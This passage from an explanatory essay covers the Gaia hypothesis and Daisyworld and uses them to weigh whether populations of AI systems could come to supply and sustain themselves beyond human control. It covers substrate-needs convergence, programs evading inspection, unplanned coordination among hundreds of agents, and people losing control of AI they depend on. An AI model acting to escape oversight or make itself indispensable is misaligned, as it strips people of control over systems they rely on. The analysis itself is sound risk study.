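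A patchwork becomes more capable by combining different skills, but copies of one model mostly have the same skills. Specialists can contribute more to a group, but they may work together less well. Copies could still specialise if people gave them different tools or information, which might give a group some of the benefits of both copies and specialists.

The July incident shows that the difficulty of coordinating does not always keep groups small. Hundreds of agents worked together even though OpenAI had not designed them to do so. But they were working on closely related problems, where a discovery by one agent could help many others, so the incident doesn't show that a group of agents could do every kind of intellectual work. Designing an aircraft, for example, would require much tighter coordination, because a change to the wings might also affect the engines, fuel tanks and landing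 gear.

More capable single agents could also make a patchwork of agents less necessary. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not complete software tasks that took people more than about three hours. Agents now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single agents improve, fewer jobs require a group, although a group may still be faster or cheaper.

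Some safeguards would make coordination harder. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping markets of AI agents separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. People would check the agents' decisions before they affected anything outside. These measures would make it harder for a dangerous network to form unnoticed but would also slow useful work, so companies would have an incentive to connect their agents without these checks.

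## How a planet could regulate itself without a plan

The agents in the July incident organised themselves by sending messages and handing out work. A system might also keep itself going if its parts have no goals and never communicate. The best-known proposal of this kind is the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. Any comparison between Gaia and machines depends on whether the idea works for a planet, which scientists have debated for fifty years.

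The chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis in the early 1970s. Their paper *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere* (1974) starts from two puzzles. First, the sun has become at least 30% brighter since life began. Under the weaker early sun, an atmosphere like today's would have kept the Earth's average temperature between −5 and −16 °C, yet Lovelock and Margulis saw strong evidence that the oceans had never frozen. Second, the air contains both oxygen and methane, which react with each other. Methane lasts only about seven years in the air, and it remains there because bacteria keep replacing it.

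The methane is evidence that living things change the planet, but not that they regulate it. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* points out that a habitable Earth could be a fortunate by-product of what organisms do for other reasons.

### Five versions of the hypothesis

People have used the name "Gaia" for claims of very different strength.

| Version | What living things do | What would count against it |
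|---|---|---|
| Influence | They change their environment | An atmosphere that would be the same without life |
| Coevolution | They change their environment and it changes them, for better or worse | Evolution that ignored changes in the environment |
| Stability | Their effects tend to cancel out disturbances | Organisms that make warm periods warmer |
| Habitability | Their effects keep conditions within the range that life needs | Organisms that nearly wipe out life |
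| Optimum | Their effects keep conditions at their best for life | Widespread shortages that organisms cause |

Hardly anyone now disputes the influence version. Lovelock and Margulis started near the other end of the table, writing that conditions on most of the Earth's surface had "never varied from those most favourable for life". Lovelock later made weaker claims. In *Geophysiology, the Science of Gaia* (1989), he wrote of a state "tolerable" for living things, and in *The living Earth* (2003), of a habitable state for "whatever is the current biota", meaning whatever is alive at the time.

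In their 1974 paper, Lovelock and Margulis thought it unlikely that organisms could have kept the early Earth warm just by giving off a greenhouse gas, because any drop in production might have started an irreversible freeze. They inferred that life must be able to sense harmful trends and act against them in time, which biologists found the hardest part to accept.

### Planets do not have offspring

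Natural selection can explain why a mammal's body temperature stays steady, because mammals that controlled it badly left fewer offspring. In 1982 the biologist Richard Dawkins described what the same explanation would require for a planet, in a passage that Meynell and Lopez (2025) quote in *Gaia*. There would have to be many rival planets, most of them dead because their regulation had failed. The successful planets would also have to spread copies of their life to new ones. The Earth has no known rivals or offspring, so it does not meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

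Regulation might instead have evolved through ordinary selection among the organisms on one planet. The biochemist Ford Doolittle argued against this in 1981. An organism that harms the global environment may not suffer for thousands or millions of years, and in the meantime it can replace its less harmful relatives.

Suppose a kind of plankton makes a gas that cools the planet, and making it slows the plankton's growth by 2%. Every organism benefits from the cooling, whether or not it makes the gas. A mutant that doesn't make the gas grows 2% faster, and would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 460 generations. If plankton divide once a day, that takes 15 months, which is far too soon for the loss of cooling to harm the mutant.

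### Daisyworld

In *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, Watson and Lovelock (1983) used a model of an imaginary planet, Daisyworld, to show that regulation can arise without foresight or sacrifice. Daisyworld has no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect, and only black and white daisies grow there. The albedo, or fraction of sunlight reflected, is 25% for black daisies, 50% for bare ground and 75% for white daisies.

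Both kinds of daisy grow best at 22.5 °C and stop growing at 5 °C and 40 °C. At a local temperature T, their growth rate is

β = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)²

Daisies spread only onto bare ground and die at a rate of 0.3, so the area of either kind grows when its growth rate multiplied by the bare fraction of the planet is more than 0.3.

The planet's temperature depends on its average albedo, A. It settles where the heat the planet gives off equals the sunlight it absorbs:

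5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × (T + 273)⁴ = 917 × L × (1 − A)

Both sides are in watts per square metre. L is the brightness of the sun, where 1 is its present level. The 917 is much higher than the average sunlight on the real Earth, partly to make up for the missing greenhouse effect.

If the planet is bare and L is 1, the right-hand side is 917 × 0.5, or 458.5. Dividing this by 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and taking the fourth root gives a temperature of about 300 K, or about 27 °C.

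Daisies also affect the temperature of the ground they cover. Black patches absorb more sunlight, and with the paper's values they are always 10 °C warmer than white patches. The two kinds compete for the same ground and die at the same rate, so they can coexist only if they grow equally fast. Because the growth curve is symmetrical, this happens only when the black patches are at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C, five degrees either side of the best temperature. Both then have a growth rate of 0.918, and daisies cover about 67% of the planet.

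Now suppose the sun brightens and every patch warms by 1 °C. The white daisies, which were too cold, grow faster, at a rate of 0.948. The black daisies, which were already too hot, slow down to 0.882. White daisies spread as black ones die back, so the planet reflects more sunlight and cools. The shift continues until the patches return to 17.5 °C and 27.5 °C.

The table shows where the planet settles, calculated from the paper's values.

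| Sunlight (L) | Bare planet | Planet with daisies | Black daisies | White daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 °C | 25 °C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 27 °C | 22 °C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 41 °C | 20 °C | 10% | 57% |

A 50% increase in sunlight heats the bare planet by 30 °C, but the planet with daisies gets slightly cooler, because each kind of patch stays at its own temperature while the cool white patches spread over more of the planet. Nothing in the model measures the planet's temperature or aims to keep it at 22 °C.

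### Why the regulation ends suddenly

Regulation works as long as white daisies can replace black ones. *Daisyworld*, a review of research on the model by Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008), reports that the black daisies die out when sunlight reaches about 1.38. After that, only changes in the area of white daisies can offset the extra heat.

At first this still works. The white patches warm from 17.5 °C towards 22.5 °C, so the daisies grow better and spread a little. They do best when L is about 1.48, where they cover 70% of the planet. Beyond that, more heat slows their growth instead, so they cover less ground, and the planet absorbs more sunlight and heats up further.

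A small loss doesn't destroy the daisies immediately, because the ones that remain have more room to grow. But each loss causes a further loss, as in the cascades described earlier. The reproduction number of these losses rises as the sun brightens, reaching one when L is about 1.56. At that point the planet is at about 31 °C and white daisies still cover 64% of it. If the sun brightens any more, the daisies all die and the temperature rises to about 62 °C.

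An observer on Daisyworld would have little warning of the collapse. The planet would stay within a few degrees of 22 °C while sunlight nearly doubled, and just before the collapse the daisies would cover almost as much ground as they ever had.

Dimming the sun slightly would not bring the daisies back. Bare ground is much hotter than ground with daisies, so white daisies could not grow again until L fell to about 1.2. For any L between 1.2 and 1.56, the planet can either have daisies or be bare, depending on its history.

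Wood and colleagues also describe a version in which randomly chosen patches of land become permanently infertile. The loss hardly affected the temperature until about 41% of the land was infertile, enough to split the living area into separate pieces. Regulation then began to break down. Daisies in one piece could no longer compete with those in another, so a poorly suited colour could persist.

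### Is the result built into the model?

Daisyworld shows that organisms can regulate a planet without planning to, but critics reply that Watson and Lovelock chose organisms that would do so. A white daisy on a hot planet cools itself, which helps it grow, and this also cools the planet. The same trait benefits the daisy and all the others, so the plankton's problem never arises. Doolittle has called the regulation "baked in", and Wood and colleagues agree that the original model is a special case that is not particularly common in the real world.

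Watson and Lovelock had tested a version in which white clouds formed above the black daisies, so that these daisies cooled the planet instead of warming it, while staying warmer than the white ones. The white daisies died out, but the black ones still held the temperature fairly steady, though below the best level for growth. They concluded that regulation depends on the shape of the growth curve, because if life pushes the temperature too far in either direction, growth slows and the push weakens.

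Dawkins expected cheats, daisies that would save the resources needed to make pigment and still benefit from the climate the others maintained. Lovelock added grey daisies that grew faster because they made no pigment. They did well when the temperature was already good, but the black or white daisies outgrew them when it was not, so regulation continued.

Other changes do destroy regulation. In 1991 Keeling added a plant called kudzu, which was as dark as a black daisy but grew best at 33 °C. Kudzu replaced the black daisies on warm patches and kept heating the planet, which killed the white daisies at a lower level of sunlight than before. Kudzu could do little to control the temperature by itself, and eventually everything died. Like the daisies, kudzu spread wherever it grew best, but its success harmed the planet.

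In 1998 Robertson and Robinson let the daisies evolve to grow best at whatever temperature they were living at. Even slow adaptation weakened regulation, because black daisies that had adapted to the heat no longer gave way to white ones. Lenton and Lovelock objected that this allowed daisies to flourish near absolute zero. When they limited how far the daisies could adapt, regulation returned. In a later model that let both colour and optimal temperature evolve within limits, life survived but the temperature swung up and down. Cheats spread when daisies were plentiful and caused a crash. Areas that happened to have no cheats then recovered first.

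These variants make Daisyworld weak evidence about the Earth. The model shows that a planet can regulate itself without a plan, but whether one does depends on what its organisms do to their surroundings and how fast they can adapt.

### Selection by persistence

Doolittle, one of the first critics of the Gaia hypothesis, later tried to reconcile it with Darwin, mainly by arguing that selection can act on how long things last as well as how many offspring they have.

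Suppose life has begun on 1,000 planets. Half are fragile, each with a 50% chance of keeping its life through each 100 million years, and half are robust, each with a 90% chance. After a billion years, about 174 robust planets would still have life, and probably one fragile planet or none. Almost all the survivors would be robust, even though no planet had reproduced.

With only one known living planet, it is less clear what the competitors would be. Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, looks for them in the distant past. All known life descends from a single ancestor, which must have lived among other early cells whose descendants all died out. Doolittle argues that the surviving line probably lasted for a reason. Its members shared a chemistry, so they could eat one another and exchange useful genes, which may have made the group harder to wipe out.

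Doolittle had also proposed in 2017 that chemical cycles could be what persists. In the nitrogen cycle, different microbes turn nitrogen from one form into another. If one species dies out, another can take over its step, so the cycle can outlast any one species. In principle, different versions of a cycle could compete on a single planet, and the most durable could gradually replace the others.

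Persistence is a weaker explanation than ordinary natural selection. An animal with slightly better eyes can have thousands of descendants, some with even better eyes, but a planet that survives is still only one planet. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (2026), Arthur and Wilkinson, who support the Gaia hypothesis, call the basic idea almost a tautology: things that survive have properties that enable them to survive. They think the idea becomes informative when the survivors also change, because something that lasts longer has more time to acquire further protection.

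Arthur and Wilkinson also question whether Gaia needs a Darwinian explanation. In their view, Gaia has to be compatible with natural selection but doesn't have to follow from it, just as a theory of the weather has to be consistent with quantum mechanics even though nobody uses quantum mechanics to forecast rain.

### Finding stability by trial and error

*Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (Lenton, Daines and colleagues, 2018) divides the problem by scale. Ordinary natural selection can explain how organisms come to recycle nutrients locally. One microbe's waste is a resource, and any microbe that can live on it will spread. If the last microbe in the chain produces what the first one needs, all of them grow faster.

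This doesn't work for the whole atmosphere, which mixes the effects of every organism on Earth and may take a very long time to respond. Lenton and colleagues propose that sequential selection works there instead. In sequential selection, one system goes through many arrangements over time and stays longest in the stable ones.

A planet's self-regulation has been compared to a machine that the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby built in the late 1940s out of four bomb navigation devices. The machine had to keep four quantities within set limits. When one went outside its limits, the machine kept rewiring itself at random until the wiring held all four steady.

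On a planet, the rewiring would come from evolution. A new kind of organism changes the environment, and if the change makes conditions worse for life, the population may crash. In an extreme case the planet might freeze almost completely, leaving a few survivors around hot springs. Their descendants then begin again with a different mix of organisms. An arrangement that happens to be stable will last until another new organism or an outside shock disrupts it.

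Stable arrangements can be common in a planet's history even if evolution rarely produces them. Suppose only one new arrangement in ten is stable, but a stable one lasts 500 million years and an unstable one 10 million. The planet would then spend about 85% of its time in stable arrangements. But an unstable arrangement may also end all life. If each one had a 5% chance of doing so, about 31% of such planets would lose all life before reaching a stable arrangement.

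In computer models, communities can regain stability after a disruption, but they can also die out. In one model, Greenhouse World, communities usually regained stability 10 to 30 times before a newcomer caused total extinction. Another, the Flask model, simulates microbes in a container of fluid, where what helps a microbe grow has no fixed connection to its effect on the surroundings. Recycling still emerged, but "rebel" microbes sometimes grew rapidly on an unused resource and made conditions worse for the rest, which caused crashes and occasionally killed the whole population.

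The Flask model answers the charge that regulation is built in better than Daisyworld does, although its designers still chose the rules. It doesn't show that the Earth reached its present climate this way. Lenton and colleagues also accept that sequential selection can only find an arrangement that is good enough. Unlike natural selection, sequential selection cannot keep refining that arrangement.

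### What the Earth's history shows

The oceanographer Toby Tyrrell tested Lovelock's main arguments against the scientific evidence in his book *On Gaia* (2013). He summarised the results in an interview, the University of Southampton's *Gaia* (2014). Tyrrell agrees that life has greatly altered the Earth but disputes that it has kept the planet stable and favourable to life. During the ice ages, about half of all vegetation died, and falling sea levels removed most of the shallow seas where life is richest. Changes in the Earth's orbit set the timing of the ice ages, but organisms had helped make them possible by lowering carbon dioxide levels in the air.

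Nitrogen is another problem. Living things need it, and the Earth has plenty, but nearly all of it is in a form that only a few specialised organisms can use. Microbes keep it that way, so many other organisms don't get enough. Tyrrell prefers the coevolution version, in which life and its environment affect each other with no general tendency towards benefit.

These findings are strong evidence against the optimum version. They are weaker evidence against the habitability version, because life survived both the ice ages and the shortage of nitrogen.

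Kirchner (2003) argued against the stability version with evidence from an ice core drilled at Vostok in Antarctica. The core indicates that three gases that organisms produce made warm periods warmer and cold periods colder. One of them, dimethyl sulfide, was supposed to steady the climate under the CLAW hypothesis, a 1987 proposal that *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) compares with Daisyworld. According to CLAW, the gas affects how much sunlight the Earth reflects by producing particles on which cloud droplets form.

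Kirchner adds that high temperatures have gone together with high carbon dioxide for at least 300 million years, as if a thermostat were connected backwards. This longer record is less conclusive, because extra carbon dioxide from volcanoes would also raise temperatures, and the two would go together even if organisms were slowly removing the gas.

The Earth's long history of habitability is not strong evidence for regulation either. People could only have evolved on a planet where life had lasted for billions of years, so we would see a long record of survival even if it had been pure luck. Other planets could provide a fairer test. Lenton and colleagues suggest that if life tends to stabilise planets, inhabited planets should be older on average than they would be without that effect. But it is hard to know what ages to expect if life had no effect.

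The rise of oxygen is the hardest case for the idea that life keeps its surroundings habitable. Early microbes lived in air with almost no oxygen. Some then evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen as waste, and the gas built up in the atmosphere between about 2.45 and 2.3 billion years ago. Lovelock and Margulis themselves called oxygen a catastrophic pollutant. They thought it must have destroyed a vast range of species and driven others into airless mud, where their descendants still live.

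The microbes that produced the oxygen gained energy from sunlight regardless of what their waste did to other organisms. Oxygen rose again about 400 million years ago as plants spread over the land, and it eventually made large animals possible. Lovelock's later wording allows for this history, since the Earth remained habitable for whatever was then alive. But that makes the hypothesis much less reassuring, because a planet could regulate itself well and still settle into a state that kills most of its present inhabitants.

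## Whether machines could come to maintain their own conditions

Some writers have used the Gaia hypothesis to argue that a population of machines might come to keep its surroundings in a state that suits machines, without any machine intending it. Organisms with no intelligence changed a whole planet in ways that suited them, and machines also change their surroundings. The state that suits machines might not suit people, just as the rise of oxygen did not suit most of the microbes then alive.

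The argument starts from a disputed claim about the Earth, but it could fail for machines even if the claim is true. In the Daisyworld model, daisies regulate their planet only because they meet four conditions.

| What the analogy needs | Daisies | Today's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that depends on the surroundings | They spread fastest at a certain temperature | Companies build data centres where they can get land, power and chips |
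| Effects on those surroundings | They warm or cool the planet | Data centres use up power and chips and give off heat |
| Feedback between the two | Warming changes which daisies spread | Expensive power and chips discourage building, but people decide how to respond |
| Self-supply of energy and parts | They live on sunlight and grow their own tissue | People run the power stations, mines and factories |

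Ordinary machines can change their surroundings in ways that lead to more machines, as air conditioners do in a crowded city. Each one cools a room by pumping heat into the street. The hotter street makes the neighbours' air conditioners run for longer and leads more people to buy one. But this feedback reinforces the warming, whereas the daisies stabilise their planet's temperature.

No machine today meets the last condition. A solar-powered weather station collects its own energy but can't make a solar panel. A computer worm copies itself, but only on machines that people have built and plugged in. If people stopped supplying a population of machines, the machines would eventually wear out.

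The analogy could still work if machines became able to supply themselves, or if people supplied them so dependably that the machines never needed to.

### Machines that supply themselves

Lovelock expected machines to become self-sufficient and was hopeful about the result. *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an article adapted from his book *Novacene* (2019), predicts that "cyborgs" will design and build themselves, starting from today's AI systems. They would be as self-sufficient as people but made of engineered materials. Like living things, they would need a cool planet, which living things help to maintain. Lovelock concluded in a Science Focus interview, *James Lovelock*, that cyborgs would be "obliged to join us" in keeping the planet cool.

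Lovelock's argument gives limited reason to expect that cyborgs would protect people. He wrote that they would need the organic world "initially at least". According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, he also expected them to cool the Earth by other means. The better those means worked, the less the cyborgs would need living things. They would also have more reason to protect forests and plankton than to protect people, since people do little to cool the planet.

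Lovelock's cyborgs are thousands of times more intelligent than people, so they are not evidence of a risk before advanced AI. Lovelock also thought that electronic life could not arise from a planet's raw chemicals and needed living things as a "midwife". Someone would have to build the first machines that could supply themselves.

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that such machines would need agency but not much intelligence. Hossaini defines agency as the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions. Bacteria have it because they take in energy, maintain themselves and reproduce, but today's AI systems don't because they only pursue goals that people give them. Hossaini compares a population of self-maintaining machines to Gaia and thinks such a population could challenge humanity "long before it talks".

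The evidence comes from simple organisms and machines that do difficult things. Slime mould, for example, can tackle a very hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. In 1998 researchers described a crude robot that learned to avoid obstacles, partly because its limited vision and movement made the problem simpler. Hossaini argues that if such a robot could also produce its own replacements, it could spread like zebra mussels, an invasive species that does great damage without intelligence.

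However, these examples don't show that a simple machine could make its own parts. A bacterium builds itself from common chemicals inside a single cell. A robot needs motors, batteries and chips, which come from mines, refineries and factories around the world. Running these would take far more ability than steering around obstacles. Unless someone invents machines that are much easier to make, machines may need intelligence to supply themselves, even though bacteria don't.

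Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from taking energy directly from their environment. These standards would need exceptions for harmless devices such as solar garden lamps. Hossaini also suggests checking energy use across digital networks for signs of self-maintaining programs. These checks could be useful sooner, since an unexplained rise in a data centre's power use might reveal unauthorised programs. But a program running on a stolen account would look like an ordinary customer unless someone also checked who was paying.

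### The substrate-needs argument

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen go much further. They argue that self-sufficient AI would eventually destroy all biological life, even if people had given it good goals. They call this "substrate-needs convergence", a substrate being the material that something consists of. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out the argument in nine steps, which in simpler terms are:

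1. No system can fully observe, predict and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that it can't foresee.
3. Some of these effects will make some of its parts favour growth more than the system intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the system's original goals.
5. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
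6. Parts that serve their own needs will therefore gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The machines will therefore expand until they have destroyed all biological life.

The argument applies even to a single AI system. Its parts would wear out and need replacing, so they would form a population on which selection could act. The summary compares this to cancer. The immune system stops most cells that begin to multiply out of control, but some escape and kill the body they belong to.

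Ellen and some of the argument's critics agree that step 5 matters most. The summary explains the idea with two examples from physics but offers no proof. The molecules in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors in measuring them grow until the prediction is useless. If the effects of machines on the world are more like the three bodies, no controller could predict them for long.

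But a controller that checks often doesn't have to predict very far ahead or catch every copy. Suppose an unwanted design triples in number between inspections. If each inspection removes 80% of the copies, the reproduction number is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the design dies out. If each inspection removes only 60%, the number is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the design spreads. Step 5 therefore requires that some designs keep their reproduction number above one whatever the inspectors do.

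Landry and Ellen answer that inspections favour whatever escapes them. This is a real problem, as the earlier example of programs that hide from a clean-up showed, but it doesn't prove that some designs will always escape often enough to spread.

Step 7 is also weaker than it looks. The summary points out that making silicon wafers involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, but these stay inside equipment, in factories where people work. Needing such conditions inside a furnace does not mean machines would need them across the planet, and Lovelock thought machines would want the planet kept cool. Machines could also expand into space, where they would not compete with living things.

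Even if every step were correct, the argument would not show that there is a risk before advanced AI. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, limits it to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and persist over time. The summary assumes an AI system that can maintain itself and shape world events. Trading programs, worms and today's AI agents all run on power and hardware that people supply, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

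### Speed, copying errors and time

Critics have raised three main objections to the substrate-needs argument. One is that deliberate engineering works much faster than selection. In the earlier example of two competing programs, a variant with a 5% advantage took about 200 generations to take over. If the variant were hardware that lasted five years, the takeover would take 1,000 years, and engineers would have many chances to notice. The objection is weaker for software, because a program that copied itself every minute could take over in a few hours. Selection can also reuse what engineers have already made, so it doesn't have to start from random changes.

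Another objection is that digital systems can correct copying errors. Suppose an AI system keeps three copies of its goals and each has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year. If the system always restores the version that at least two copies share, the goals are lost only if two copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. With five copies, three would have to fail, and the chance falls to about one in 100 million.

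This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a flaw in the original would be in every copy (an example of common exposure). Landry and Ellen also argue that comparing copies works only when there is a correct version to compare them with. A system can check whether a file has changed, but no file lists the right behaviour for a worldwide network of mines and factories. Critics suggest keeping the AI system's goals fixed while its knowledge and equipment change. That could stop the goals from drifting, but the system might still misjudge the effects of its actions.

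A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* objected that anything possible will happen eventually given unlimited time, so an argument without a time scale is little help in deciding whether to worry. Another commenter doubted that small errors must add up to a failure, since people already run some systems with very few failures.

Supporters have suggested that extinction would take a few hundred years at most, but they have not calculated how fast selection would act. They point out that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, the Earth's surface would be hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. But the heat would be the same whatever used the energy, so this isn't evidence about selection among machines.

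### A system with people inside it

If people count as parts of the system, self-supply is no longer a problem. *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (Haff, 2014) counts people as parts of the "technosphere", along with the world's power grids, transport networks, factories, governments and other large systems. Haff argues that the technosphere partly runs itself, and that people are essential to it but have little control over it.

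Haff supports this with six rules, which include the following:

- Most people can't significantly influence a large system, because a system that responded to every individual would stop working.
- Most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere going.
- The technosphere must provide conditions in which most people can survive and work.

Another rule comes from Ashby, whose self-adjusting machine appeared earlier. To control a system, a person needs at least as many effective responses as there are ways for the system to go wrong. If a ship can go wrong in 50 ways and its captain can deal with 40 of them, the captain can't control the other ten. Engineers can simplify a ship until one captain can manage it, but nobody designed the technosphere so that a person could control it.

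People would also find it hard to give up technology. Haff estimates that it has helped the human population grow from about 10 million to nearly 10 billion, so about 999 of every 1,000 people owe their existence to it. Synthetic fertiliser alone provides around 40% of the protein people eat.

This version of the analogy doesn't require advanced AI, or even computers. It is also less threatening in one way, because a technosphere that stopped supporting people would lose the people who keep it running. But the rule only requires the technosphere to support most people, and Haff accepts that global warming and other damage could eventually make it break that rule.

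Haff's rules are general observations rather than precise laws, and they don't predict what the technosphere will do. Discard Studies' *Anthropocene Adjustments* (2016) objects that Haff treats human labour as a natural process, like an animal's metabolism, and so hides the politics and waste involved. Haff later acknowledged other criticisms of this physical view. The disagreement has practical consequences. If particular companies and investors make the technosphere grow, voters and governments know whom to restrain, but if the growth comes from the system as a whole, restraining any one company may change very little.

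### What drives the growth of data centres

Data centres meet the first two conditions of the analogy, and feedback can either slow or speed up their construction. If they use enough power and chips to push up prices, new ones cost more to build, and neighbours who face higher electricity bills may oppose the next project. But more data centres also allow companies to offer better or cheaper AI, which attracts customers and investors, who pay for more data centres.

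At present, human investors and managers drive the feedback behind this growth, and the machines affect it mainly by being useful or seeming likely to be. If investors lost confidence while the machines stayed the same, most construction would stop, and the existing data centres would run only while someone paid for power and repairs. Greater confidence would likewise speed up construction without any change in the machines.

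Haff's view still partly explains how the investors behave. A company that stopped building might lose customers to its rivals, and its shareholders might replace the chief executive with someone who would build. People make every decision, but competition limits their choices. Voters face a similar limit, because a company that can't build in one town may build in another.

The answer could change if people handed over more of these decisions. For example, investment funds might let AI agents choose which companies to back, and those companies might let other agents order chips and select sites. A loss of confidence among people would then have less effect on construction. But the agents would still need people who were willing to build, and money that people accepted.

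### If people and AI became one evolutionary unit

Machines still depend on people, which weakened Butler's case in 1863 and is why today's machines fail the fourth condition. That dependence is less reassuring if, as the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey suggests, people and AI could come to depend on each other so closely that they evolve as one unit.

In nature, complex cells, including those in the human body, arose when two kinds of microbe joined and began to reproduce together. Their descendants then succeeded or failed as a pair.

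Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) describes an experiment in which an outside rule had a similar effect. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria. Every two days they discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green bacteria, which grew faster, had taken over after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, both colours survived, because the green bacteria could no longer succeed by crowding out the red ones.

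Rainey suggests that a law could do the same for people and AI. It would require everyone to have an AI device and pass its contents on to their children's devices. Each person-device pair would then have something like offspring, and Lewontin's conditions could apply to the pair. The device would depend on the person from the start, and over generations people would come to depend on their devices too.

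There are reasons to doubt this would happen soon. Human generations are so long that even a pair with a clear advantage would need thousands of years to take over. Inheritance would also have to be reliable. If a company updated every customer's AI on the same night, the differences between families' devices could disappear, leaving little variation for selection to act on. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that contains the paper, calls this line of enquiry "more speculative" than others in the issue.

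Businesses could change much faster. Companies compete, but they don't ordinarily have offspring. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out that they could if their routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were in an AI system that someone could copy. Suppose a chain of clinics let an AI system handle its hiring, training and schedules. An investor could install a copy in another city, and the copy would recruit new staff and run new clinics in much the same way. If the most profitable clinics produced the most copies, selection would act on the AI and its staff together, and would probably favour staff who followed the system's instructions.

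This would require only a system good enough to run a business with human help, not advanced AI. It would still be closer to the breeder scenario than to the ecosystem scenario because investors would decide which systems to copy, though the staff would have little influence over that decision.

Rainey warns that having created AI wouldn't guarantee people control of the combined unit. When the two microbes joined, one became the ancestor of the cell's nucleus, which directs much of the cell's activity. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. The cell needs its mitochondria, but they don't control it. People could similarly remain essential to machines while losing control over them.

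The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises a related paper by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, which describes a scenario where people provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information. Hochberg considers such a change not "necessarily threatening", because earlier evolutionary transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life. But a stable whole may be bad for its parts, as the mitochondrion's history suggests. The whole also might not have a mind of its own. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a unit of evolution would need further organisation to count as a single thinking being.

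People could still refuse to supply the machines, but only if they could manage without them. If no one at a hospital could still schedule operations without its AI system, switching off the system would stop the operations too.

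## Whether such failures could grow into a catastrophe

Most of the failures described so far ended within days or weeks. Such a failure would become a catastrophe only if a vital system stayed broken until many people died or nobody could rebuild it, or if people permanently lost control of machines they could not live without.

Sceptics have several reasons to doubt that disruption would lead to a catastrophe. Machines need power, repairs and money, which people can withdraw. Attackers adapt, but so do defenders. Competing populations often settle into a balance that people can tolerate. People also sometimes blame AI for ordinary faults, which makes the danger look greater than it is.

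### Withdrawing power, repairs and money

Today's machines still depend on people for their supplies, so people don't have to outwit a population of machines to stop it. For example, an agent on a rented computer stops when nobody pays the bill.

People can also stop using a system before it does serious harm. On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted departures nationwide after communications between its control centres failed. The roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air all landed safely, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026).

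The halt lasted almost five hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day. A country can't turn off its water for a month the way it can stop flights for an afternoon. Suppose the programs that run a city's pumps start reacting to one another and waste $1 million of water and electricity a day. Switching them off would cost $20 million a day, because nobody knows how to run the pumps by hand. The city would sensibly leave the programs running because they are so useful, even though they do nothing to prevent a shutdown.

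The city could change this by keeping manual controls and training people to use them. If that cut the cost of a shutdown to $500,000 a day, switching the programs off would be the cheaper choice. So the objection holds for machines that people can do without, and preparation can let people do without more of them.

People also have to know what to switch off. OpenAI had the means to stop its own agents in July 2026, but it took 12 days to discover the attack.

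### Attackers and defenders

Defenders have a good record against malicious programs. The worm outbreaks described earlier all ended within days, and Boudry expects defenders to cope with evolving AI as they have with malware.

AI is now speeding up this contest. In November 2026, Google warned that hackers were using AI systems that scan software updates, identify the flaw each one fixes and build an attack on it without human help (Los Angeles Times, *‘It’s not fine’*, 2026). Each update therefore gives attackers a clue about how to break into machines that have not installed it.

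Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines install a fix each week. If attackers need four weeks to build an attack, about 6% of the machines are still vulnerable when it is ready, compared with 91% if they need one day.

Defenders can install fixes sooner, but then they have less time to test them. Suppose a company installs 50 updates a year and one in 500 causes an outage. It will have an outage about once every ten years. If it installs 250 updates a year and, with less testing, one in 100 causes an outage, it will have two or three outages a year. The company might keep every attacker out and still have less reliable systems than before. AI could also help test the updates, so it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

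A worm with fixed instructions can't analyze an update, so this part of the problem depends on how capable the attackers' machines are as well as how many they have.

### Balance between rivals

Programs that live off people may be limited in how far they can spread, much as a parasite that kills all its hosts dies out with them. Suppose criminals run programs that extort money from businesses. Each copy earns $100 a day when there are few copies, but every additional 1,000 copies reduce each copy's daily earnings by $10, because they compete for the same victims. If a copy costs $40 a day to run, the criminals have no reason to run more than 6,000. If better defences raise the cost to $70, the limit falls to 3,000.

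This calculation doesn't show that the businesses could tolerate 6,000 copies. The limit also protects victims only if the attackers depend on them. NotPetya's makers wanted to paralyse organisations rather than live off them. An attacker with other sources of income can destroy one kind of victim entirely, just as cats that live mainly on an island's rabbits can wipe out its birds, because the rabbits keep the cats alive when birds become scarce.

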